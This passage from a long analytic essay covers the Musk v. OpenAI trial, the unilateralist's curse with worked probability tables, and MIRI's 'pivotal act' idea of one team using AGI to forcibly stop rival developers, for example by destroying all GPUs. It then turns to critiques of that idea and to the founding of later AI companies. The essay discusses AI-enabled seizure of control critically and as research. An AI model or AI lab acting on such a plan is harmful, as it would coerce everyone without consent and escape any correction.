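Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI published its Charter, a public statement of its commitments, that April. In 2019 it created a company whose investors could earn limited profits, under the non-profit's overall control. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and says he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. It also says he turned down several offers of shares. This account counts in Musk's favour if he wanted to avoid a structure he thought wrong, but it also suits OpenAI's claim that he knew about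 the change and let it happen.

### The trial

Musk sued in 2024, and the case reached a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to reverse OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board.

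Altman testified that Musk had promised his control would be temporary but refused to put this in a contract, and that Musk had talked about passing control on to his children. The first claim fits with Brockman and Sutskever having wanted an ironclad agreement and not getting one. The second would be more damaging, because protecting humanity from Google wouldn't require Musk to leave AGI to his children. But it doesn't appear in the 2017 emails, so it depends on Altman's memory of a conversation almost nine years earlier with a man who was now suing him. Even if Musk said it, it may have been a passing remark in a long negotiation rather than a plan.

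Musk's own evidence included private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, which came out in the case. In them, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context, but the notes still support what Brockman had admitted in September about the influence of money. Musk had also been right to suspect that he was funding what would become a commercial company. When he complained about OpenAI's direction in October 2022, Altman conceded that "this feels bad" but said that they had seen no other way to raise enough money.

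The weakness in Musk's case is that he had been ready to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company with himself in charge. By the time he sued, he also owned xAI, a direct competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had come with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). In 2015, OpenAI's founders had given the same rival as their reason for starting a non-profit.

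Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) describes how Musk presented himself at trial as an altruist who had been tricked, but both sides gave up the moral high ground that had once set OpenAI apart. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. For his three claims to be timely, the harm had to have happened after certain dates, which The American Bazaar gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jury answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether Musk would have given up control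 in 2017.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought such an appeal would rarely be possible because time limits are usually a clear rule (Syracuse University College of Law, *He Took Too Long*). That summer xAI appealed to the same court in a separate case against OpenAI, about trade secrets and data centres.

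## Why well-meaning people who act alone act too often (2012–2020)

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a situation in which several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and all of them want only what is best for everybody. They found that harmful actions will happen too often, and that the problem gets worse as the group grows. At least two of OpenAI's founders said money had swayed them, but this finding gives a reason to doubt that people with purer motives would have done better.

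The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on risks to humanity as a whole, which Nick Bostrom then directed, put out the working paper. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg published a revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, in a philosophy journal in 2016.

### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. One landowner who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause this, however many others would have advised against it.

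Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, and their model of it is simple. *N* people each consider the same action, which has a true value *V\** for the common good. Nobody knows *V\**, which may be positive or negative. Each person's estimate equals *V\** plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V\** is negative, a person goes wrong only when their error is larger than −*V\**, which happens with probability

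*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**).

The probability that at least one of the *N* people goes wrong is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a standard bell curve, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1, and the true value of the action is −1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 29 percent with two people, almost exactly 50 percent with four, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten.

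Nobody in this model is selfish, and each person is as likely to underrate the action as to overrate it. But the errors don't cancel out, because nobody averages the estimates. Whoever has the highest estimate decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. The problem hardly arises for good actions. If the true value were +1, nothing would happen only if all five people underestimated it by enough not to act, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

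One of the historical cases in the 2016 paper resembles the reasoning of OpenAI's founders. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that this triggered Britain's bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, because historians usually trace the project to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project. He had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both mistakes had made speaking up look better than it was, as one would expect of somebody who acts when others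 hold back.

### Adding self-serving bias

Bostrom and colleagues deliberately left bias out of the model. In a footnote to the 2013 version, they note only that optimism would raise the risk further, for reasons unrelated to the curse. The experiments on self-serving belief give some reason to add bias. The figures below extend the model with a bias of arbitrary size and don't come from either paper.

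Suppose all five people still want the common good but also stand to gain from the action, and this raises each estimate by 0.5. The true value is still −1. One person deciding alone now wrongly acts 31 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 84 percent. The table compares this with other ways the five could decide.

| How five people decide | Harmful action goes ahead, no bias | Harmful action goes ahead, each estimate 0.5 too high |
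|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 84% |
| One person, named in advance, decides for all | 16% | 31% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 17% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 13% |

Voting helps a great deal in both columns, but it corrects independent error much better than shared bias. If one voter is unusually optimistic, the other four will probably disagree, whereas a shared bias pushes all five votes in the same direction. A bigger electorate would still reduce the 17 percent, because each voter is right more often than not, but that stops being true once the bias is larger than the harm. If every estimate were 1.5 too high, each person would favour the harmful action 69 percent of the time and a vote of five would approve it 83 percent of the time, so the group would do better to let one randomly chosen member decide.

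The risk therefore depends on who votes. If three of the five voters in the table had nothing to gain and so no bias, the risk under majority voting would fall from 17 percent to 7 percent. A LessWrong commenter made a related point with an imaginary population in which 90 percent of people get their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement looks like an overwhelming majority but reflects only one person's judgement. Five executives who hold shares in the same company and have spent years reading the same memos may not be much more independent than the guru's followers.

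The model also assumes that an action has the same value no matter who takes it, while AI insiders usually believe that it matters who controls AGI. But the arithmetic still works if five companies each consider seizing control and any of these seizures would do harm. Each company then judges a different action, but a single company's misjudgment is still enough to cause harm.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral concern, gives reasons to think this version is worse. People tend to overrate their own ideas. Those who make the most mistakes will more often act when they shouldn't, and will then make more mistakes carrying out the plan. So the company that goes ahead is likely to be worse than average at judging whether it should, and perhaps at everything that comes afterwards.

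### Ways of holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People in a unilateralist situation who are acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole can expect to act as often as it should. The principle doesn't require anyone to change their mind, and one of the paper's slogans is "comply in action, defy in thought".

The most obvious way to follow it is to share information and arguments before anyone acts. If this works, it gives the best results of any method in the table. But people may not know who else is in a position to act, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous action. They may also still disagree after hearing everything.

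Somebody who can't consult the others can require a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the threshold should be if harmful and beneficial actions are equally common and their true values follow a standard bell curve around zero. Two people should then each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. If the true value is −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance that at least one of four people acts from 50 percent to 9 percent. It also prevents some beneficial actions, so an action with a true value of 0.5 happens 77 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

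Self-serving bias undoes much of this reduction in risk. If each of the four estimates is 0.5 too high, the risk goes back up from 9 percent to 24 percent. The four people could cancel the bias exactly by raising the bar another 0.5, but only if they knew that they were biased and by how much.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical people who can't communicate all follow the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the expected outcome by departing from it. One person therefore can't expect to do better by going ahead when the shared rule calls for caution. But the proof assumes that the people are identical, and someone who wants to make an exception for themselves will say that they are better informed than the others. That claim depends on comparing themselves with their rivals, the comparison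 that self-interest can distort most easily.

The higher bar works because sensible people ask what it would mean if nobody else acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works this out for scientists who could each publish the same risky paper. Suppose there are 15 scientists, the paper is equally likely to do good or harm, and each scientist gets a private signal that is right 75 percent of the time. A scientist with a favourable signal can ignore the cases in which somebody else publishes, because the paper comes out anyway. Her decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If they were simply following their own signals, all 14 signals must have been unfavourable, so the paper is almost certainly harmful.

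But if all 15 scientists reason like this, none of them will publish whatever their indication, so the others' silence carries no information and each again has only their own indication to go on. One stable solution is for every scientist with a favourable indication to publish with a probability of about 15 percent. By the post's formulas, perfectly rational scientists who follow this solution without communicating will publish a harmful paper 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone follows their own indication and less than 2 percent if they vote.

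The evidence on whether real people reason this way is mixed. In experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, buyers bid for an object whose seller knew its value and would accept only a bid that covered it. Buyers should have considered what the seller's acceptance would imply about that value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that they bid 3.78 on average when the fully rational bid was 3.00, and 0.74 when it was 1.00. In a version where ignoring what acceptance implies still leads to the right bid, they bid 2.03 on average, against a correct 2.00. The buyers therefore erred because they overlooked what other people's choices revealed, not because they were generally reckless or timid, and whether they bid too much or too little depended on the set-up.

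The LessWrong post mentions more encouraging studies. One found that individual jurors in an experiment did adjust for the effects of a unanimity rule, and another found that firms bidding in US federal auctions were impressively rational. But firms that bid regularly can learn from their losses, while nobody will get repeated chances to decide whether to take control of AGI.

People can also defer to someone else's decision without working anything out. Almost any rule for choosing who decides would help. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk to that of a single person, however large the group. More realistically, people can follow existing laws and customs or set up a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until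 they could discuss the dangers. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines that most of them accepted.

Deferring to national law works less well for a technology with worldwide effects. Without an international rule, countries are also in a unilateralist situation, and the most optimistic one decides. When no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one and acting only if a majority of those able to act would approve. People often overestimate how many others agree with them, but the exercise should still restrain optimists who know they are optimists. It won't restrain a founder who thinks the imagined voters, his rivals, are the danger.

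### When anyone can say no

The curse also works in reverse. If an action needs everybody's consent, the most pessimistic person decides, and good actions happen too rarely. In Norse mythology, Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. Similarly, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Many vetoes serve national interests, but even if all five members wanted only the common good, they would block 58 percent of resolutions with a true value of +1, given the errors assumed above.

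Acting alone and needing unanimous consent are the two ends of a scale. The table shows what happens when five unbiased people require different numbers of approvals.

| Approvals needed | Harmful action (true value −1) goes ahead | Good action (true value +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

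If harmful and good proposals are equally common, and wrongly going ahead is as bad as wrongly holding back, a simple majority is best. Requiring four approvals becomes better once wrongly going ahead is more than about five times as bad. Giving everyone a veto makes sense only if wrongly going ahead is about 150 times as bad. Someone who thinks a mistake with AGI could kill everyone may well accept that ratio, but someone who expects delay to be fatal too will not.

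People can't always tell which end of the scale a person is at. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, one participant considered what an expert should do about an online post containing information that laypeople don't recognise as dangerous. Readers will know to vote the post down only if the expert explains the danger, but the explanation looks very much like one person trying to silence another.

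### The historical case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Mavericks and dissidents have often brought about what people now regard as progress, against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. The 2013 paper includes an example, omitted from the 2016 version, that they call embarrassing for their argument. They say the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

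Hornbein (2020) noticed the omission and took the argument further on LessWrong, in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He listed other people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. He also argued that anyone who wants to act alone already faces plenty of resistance, from loyalty to friends and the loss of funding to prison and torture, and that a general principle of conformity would only add to it. He thought that people already understood the dangers in fields where caution is necessary, such as weapons technology. He concluded that anyone who wants to stop an action should explain the specific harm it would do.

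Bostrom and colleagues offered several answers. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. Scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, in which case the principle has become more useful now that scientists win prizes for originality. Humanity may also have been lucky. If all the risks that inventors took amounted to one big bet on science, its success doesn't show that the bet was wise. In the 2013 paper, they concede that if the old deference persists, removing only the curse could make things worse.

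The historical question remains open, because Hornbein lists only famous successes and Bostrom and colleagues give no figures on failures. But several of the best-known cases don't fit the model, which, as one commenter on Hornbein's post pointed out, assumes that everybody wants the common good. Tubman and the slaveholders had different aims, so their disagreement with her was no evidence that she had misjudged anything. Galileo forced nobody to accept his theory, and other astronomers could check it.

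Armstrong (2016) offers a better way to decide when the principle applies in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepts the argument but thinks society often has the problem under control already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. An entrepreneur can try an idea that most people think is worthless, because if most people are right, it will usually fail. Armstrong says people should worry about the curse where no such protection exists. His examples are small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

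Hornbein is therefore mostly right about research, business and dissent, where mistakes are small, reversible or mainly hurt the person who makes them, while Bostrom and colleagues are right about irreversible actions that harm people who had no say in them. Commenters disagreed with Hornbein about how many such actions modern technology allows. One thought inventions can now decide humanity's whole future, and another replied that people in every age could have said the same. Someone can agree with the second commenter about most inventions and still count seizing control with AGI as one of these dangerous actions, since its purpose is to leave nobody else able to reverse it.

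### Who belongs to the group

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't have. The principle of conformity implies that Ellsberg should have kept quiet if the group consists of those officials, but it may well imply that he should have published if the group includes the American public. Bostrom and colleagues prefer the second answer, though they leave open how to decide in general who belongs to the group.

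The principle could even help people who want to take power, if they apply it only within their own group. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if any one of them withdrew. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he sees fit than if they all defer to the majority. A footnote adds that the bosses might sincerely believe they were serving the common good. Similarly, if the leaders of an AI company had convinced themselves that they should seize power, and applied the principle only among themselves, a lone objector would be expected to go along. This matters for judging insiders who have broken ranks at AI companies, whose cases come later.

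Limiting the vote to those who are able to act also biases the result, because it excludes people who could have developed the ability but didn't because they judged the action harmful. The leaders of the top AI companies, almost by definition, thought building AGI was a good idea, or at least better than leaving it to others. Researchers who thought nobody should build it mostly don't run such companies. A vote among five chief executives would therefore leave out much of the pessimistic end of the range of views, even if none of the five was biased by money or status.

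Letting everybody vote creates a different problem when the decision depends on secret information. Scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air can't hold a public vote on publishing the method without revealing it. The 2013 paper suggests that they should imagine how people would vote if they knew the secret. But then the scientists decide what everyone else would say, and they may easily imagine a public that agrees with them.

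## The proposal that one safe team should act for everyone (2015–2022)

Bostrom and colleagues advised people to hold back when others who could act disagree with them. In the same years, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI developed an argument that favored acting alone. They thought that if humanity survived the arrival of AGI, the most likely reason would be that one careful group had used its own AI to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. They called this a pivotal act.

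The term originally had a broader meaning. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", which required neither force nor a single team. He kept the definition strict so that people couldn't apply the term to any work that might help a little. According to the post, discussion took off only around 2020 and 2021, and most people picked up the meaning from context.

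### Why being careful isn't enough

In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future to what would have to happen first. People would need a long, stable period to work out what they want, because anyone who rushed to fix humanity's course would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI might cause an irreversible catastrophe. MIRI thought this would take a new technology, and that having an AGI develop it was the most likely way to get it in time. Time seemed short because MIRI's senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner, according to *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). MIRI wanted the AGI to be "minimal", with no more ability than the job required, because extra abilities would make it harder to align.

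Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster that he published in June 2022. The steps are roughly these:

1. An AI far more capable than people will kill everyone unless its makers have aligned it, and they won't get a second try.
2. Chips and methods spread, so other groups will soon be able to build such an AI too. Yudkowsky guessed that five more would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
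3. If the first group holds back, or builds something too weak to be dangerous, it only delays the disaster. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarked, but building one doesn't stop anybody else.
4. The first group with an AI it can control must therefore use it to stop the rest.
5. Nothing mild would be enough. If it were, people could do it now without AGI.

His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run advanced AI. He offered it as a placeholder, saying he didn't advocate it and that it slightly overstated the power needed. But he wrote that every real candidate was too far outside respectable opinion to share, so readers had to judge the idea without seeing an actual proposal.

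This argument supplies a step missing from OpenAI's founding story. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, but it isn't obvious why being first would protect anybody. If a careful company builds a safe AI and doesn't interfere with anyone else, a careless one can still build a deadly AI the next year. On Yudkowsky's premises, the careful company has prevented nothing unless it stops the others, who haven't agreed to be stopped. The duty to prevent a disaster therefore becomes a duty to act on the world without its consent, even for people who don't want power.

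The plan also relied more on the people in charge than Yudkowsky's 2004 design did. In that design, the AI was to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, whereas a minimal AGI would carry out the tasks its operators set. Relying on operators brings back the danger he described in 2008, that power would corrupt the people who held it.

### What the team must believe about itself

MIRI required such a team to have trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, strict secrecy, and a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety. It said in 2017 that no existing project met all these conditions, so nobody could cite them as permission to act. But it didn't say who should decide when a project qualified. Outsiders would find it hard to assess a project that kept its research secret, which would leave the decision to the project's own leaders. They might judge themselves too favorably,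 since nearly everyone in Tappin and McKay's study overrated their own morals.

*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. At least two readers had mistaken it for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI. The list did end with the kind of research MIRI was asking donors to fund, and they gave about $2.5 million, but any charity explains why its work matters. For someone at a leading AI company, though, this forecast isn't much different from an instruction. If humanity's best hope is a trustworthy team with a head start, that person will naturally ask whether it could be their team.

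The team must also believe that it has solved a problem that almost everyone else has failed to solve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* observed that the case for a pivotal act depends almost entirely on alignment remaining unsolved. If other groups could build trustworthy AI, nobody would need to stop them. Alignment therefore has to be too hard for the others but manageable for this team. MIRI answered that a limited system is easier to align than an unlimited one. That makes the combination possible, but only if the difficulty falls within a narrow range. In a 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, however, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that he was uncertain how hard alignment would be, and that on some of the most important questions the past decade's evidence suggested it would be easier.

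Paul Christiano, who had defended the founding of OpenAI, raised a further problem in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI could permanently disempower humanity and that governments might well mishandle their response. But he wrote that a team strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see the team as a threat to their existence. The team has to believe that it would use overwhelming power for one limited purpose and then stop.

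Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted in October 2022 that having one team act for everyone was an enormous moral hazard. He wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration ought to be in charge, but none existed, so the job would fall to whoever was in position to do it. He thought they should end the danger and then leave the larger questions to a process that let people's moral views keep developing. He was hopeful that they would. As far as he knew, every serious alignment researcher was trying not to impose their own values on the future, which he thought a cynic wouldn't have predicted.

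A cynic who had read Yudkowsky's 2008 posts might have predicted this, since the young revolutionary in them is also sincere before he gains power. But the researchers Soares described were thinking about how to give up power years before they could have any.

Small errors in these beliefs also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan works only if the team gets AGI first, controls it, manages to stop the others and then gives up its power. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan works about 6 percent of the time. A team that moderately overestimates itself and puts each chance at 70 percent will expect the plan to work 24 percent of the time, nearly four times the actual rate.

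### What the plan does to the people who hold it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had once worked at MIRI, argued against the idea two months before "AGI Ruin" appeared. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he wrote that he had heard the argument from dozens of people. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen were serious. When pressed, they said that AI companies had a moral duty to forcibly shut down other AI companies, because otherwise nobody would do it. He was relieved that the most successful companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't seem to agree.

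Critch argued that the intention does harm long before anyone can act on it. A company that plans to overpower its rivals must hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the company grows too large for everyone to know one another, its members will start to suspect colleagues who express opinions that are ordinary outside it. If they ever get a powerful technology, they'll feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them.

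He added in a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that the head of such a company would have reason to fear the staff. An employee willing to break into other people's property for the greater good might one day steal the company's AI and use it against the company, for a different idea of the greater good.

These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that tried the plan. If he is right, the plan tends to produce the wrong team to carry it out, because researchers who doubt that their group should act for everyone are less likely to join or stay, and they are the ones most likely to say that the AI isn't ready.

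Rivals would probably find out about the plan, since staff change jobs. Critch expected them to fear for their property and physical safety, and to race harder and take more risks in response. Some would want to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. Christiano thought Yudkowsky also greatly underestimated how strongly and effectively governments would respond. The team's belief that everyone else is reckless could therefore be partly self-fulfilling.

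One defender of pivotal acts, replying to Critch, objected to making the subject shameful. The defender argued that many people privately thought such an act might be necessary, and that if they were right, planning one in a last-minute rush would be far more dangerous than planning it after years of open debate. This is a good argument for discussing the idea, and discussion would expose believers to criticism from outside their own group. But it doesn't answer Critch's concern about a company that adopts the idea as its plan. Another participant replied that social pressure on LessWrong favored pivotal acts, because many people there treated sudden, decisive acts as orthodoxy and dismissed gentler proposals as unworkable.

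### From "someone must act" to "we must act alone"

Critch accepted most of the argument's premises, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects carried on, one of them would probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denied that the first team must therefore stop them by itself. He argued that long before a company has AGI, it is likely to develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch also thought that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to build the means to do so. In the sequel, he proposed a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change.

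In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a commenter complained that the term "pivotal act" "nudges people to come up with heroic actions", when people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Critics of heroic responsibility had made a similar complaint.

Another of Critch's readers replied that nobody had committed a fallacy. The reader wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling something the United Nations' job does no good if you have no way to make the United Nations care. In the reader's view, the people Critch was criticising were much more pessimistic than he was about persuading anyone. That seems a fair description of many of them, and it means the dispute is about how governments behave rather than about logic.

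Yudkowsky replied that Critch had made coercion sound milder by leaving it vague. Critch's example of a pivotal process was a worldwide network of devices that would shut down rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". He had a point, because dividing coercion among many institutions doesn't remove it. But Critch's version doesn't require any one group to believe that it alone can be trusted. Critch described the choice as a trade-off between doing the most good single-handedly and respecting other people's boundaries and consent.

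Christiano thought that preferring to act alone rather than persuade others required extreme confidence about the details of government policy, which an expert might conceivably have but Yudkowsky didn't seem to. He also thought that ordinary policy influence would need unusual success, but that its chance of working was much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all. If a team gives its own plan a 5 percent chance and can't pursue both, it should choose that plan only if it is more than 95 percent sure that persuasion will fail, and it must be surer still if it trusts its own AI less.

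Neither man's record justifies that much confidence. One participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) judged Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's, though not by a huge margin, and recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader of Critch's first post suspected that pessimism about regulation came partly from the libertarian background of some of the field's founders. If so, the founders' distrust of governments made acting alone look necessary, whether or not they wanted power.

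### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI continued to believe that one team would have to act for everyone, but it lost confidence that a team would be able to do so safely. By 2020 it had acknowledged that the research programme it launched in 2017 had largely failed. "AGI Ruin" argued that someone would have to perform a pivotal act, but that nobody was on course to build an AI that could do it safely.

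Then ChatGPT came out, and politicians began to discuss the risk of extinction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest AI systems, with no exception for governments or armies. That year MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans its first priority, and ranked its technical research below policy and public communication. It said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the change in public discussion had made meaningful regulation more likely. It also thought humanity was more likely than before to take on a large project to end the acute risk period. MIRI had described ending that period as its aim in 2017, but now looked to governments to achieve it.

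Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't reliably choose what a superintelligence will want, and that they won't survive the first serious mistake. They call for an international ban, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips and force as a last resort against those who defy it. The "anyone" in the title includes even the most careful team, so if they're right, it doesn't matter which team most deserves to have a superintelligence.

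The change is also some evidence that MIRI was not motivated by attachment to the role of saviour. MIRI had spent years telling donors that the world needed research like its own, then said publicly that its main programme had failed. People attached to that role would have found it easier to say they needed more time and money. MIRI's new role also has rewards, including a bestselling book, but its success depends on other people agreeing.

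MIRI reasonably changed its mind about governments after seeing how the public reacted to ChatGPT. It could do so because nobody had yet been able to act on the old belief. If a team had carried out a pivotal act in 2022, certain that the world would never listen, it would have relied on a judgement that MIRI revised within a year.

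## Anthropic and later companies repeat the founding argument (2020–2026)

By 2023 MIRI thought nobody could safely build a superintelligence. Several people who shared its fears and had helped build OpenAI instead started new AI companies. They gave versions of the reason Altman had given Musk in 2015, that AI was coming anyway and it would be better if the right people built it.

### Three companies and the people they distrusted

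Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the following year. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Unlike OpenAI's founding argument, this one would justify building such models even if every rival were careful.

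The essay names no distrusted rival and never claims outright that others would build AI anyway. Amodei made that claim in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him in 2025 about leaving OpenAI, he said, without naming Altman, that people who work for insincere leaders are contributing to something bad. In his essays, he most wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

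Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic. xAI stated on its website that its goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe", and Musk argued that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He distrusted OpenAI, which he accused of training its models to lie, and he distrusted Google because of his quarrel with Page.

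Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, seven months after he had voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, to keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", and to advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A laboratory without products or release dates looks like a response to OpenAI, which Sutskever had just left, though the founders didn't name a rival either.

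### Would others have built it anyway?

Other companies would probably have built large models without Anthropic, since OpenAI, Google and DeepMind were all training them by 2021. But Anthropic's founders had helped to bring this about. By Anthropic's account, members of the founding team found in 2019 that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and data, a pattern known as "scaling laws", and then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. This knowledge was public by the time they left OpenAI, so they could truthfully say that others would use it.

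The claim is about whether somebody will build powerful AI, but the danger also depends on when. "Nearly as fast" is compatible with each additional company speeding up development a little. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that gets AI to those levels a few months sooner does some harm, even if AI was certain to reach them eventually.

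### Safer than whom?

Up to four of five companies can be safer than the worst, but only one can be the safest. Founders can more easily defend the claim to be safer than the worst, but that claim doesn't justify joining the race.

Suppose that five companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and that their chances of causing a catastrophe if they do are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. The overall risk is the average, 20 percent. Without the company at 25 percent, the average would be 18.75 percent, so that company increases the overall risk even though it is safer than the worst one. Without the company at 15 percent, the average would be 21.25 percent, so that company reduces the risk, but by only 1.25 points. If its presence makes everyone hurry enough to add two points to each company's risk, it also increases the overall risk.

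In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control superintelligent AI. These grades support Anthropic's claim to be safer than most and count against xAI's. They also suggest that the leading companies are much closer to one another than any of them is to having an adequate plan.

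Founders also have to expect their company to stay careful once it is rich. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously from going faster. The company does concede in the essay that its work may bias its views, but only on how fast AI will progress.

### A model of the race

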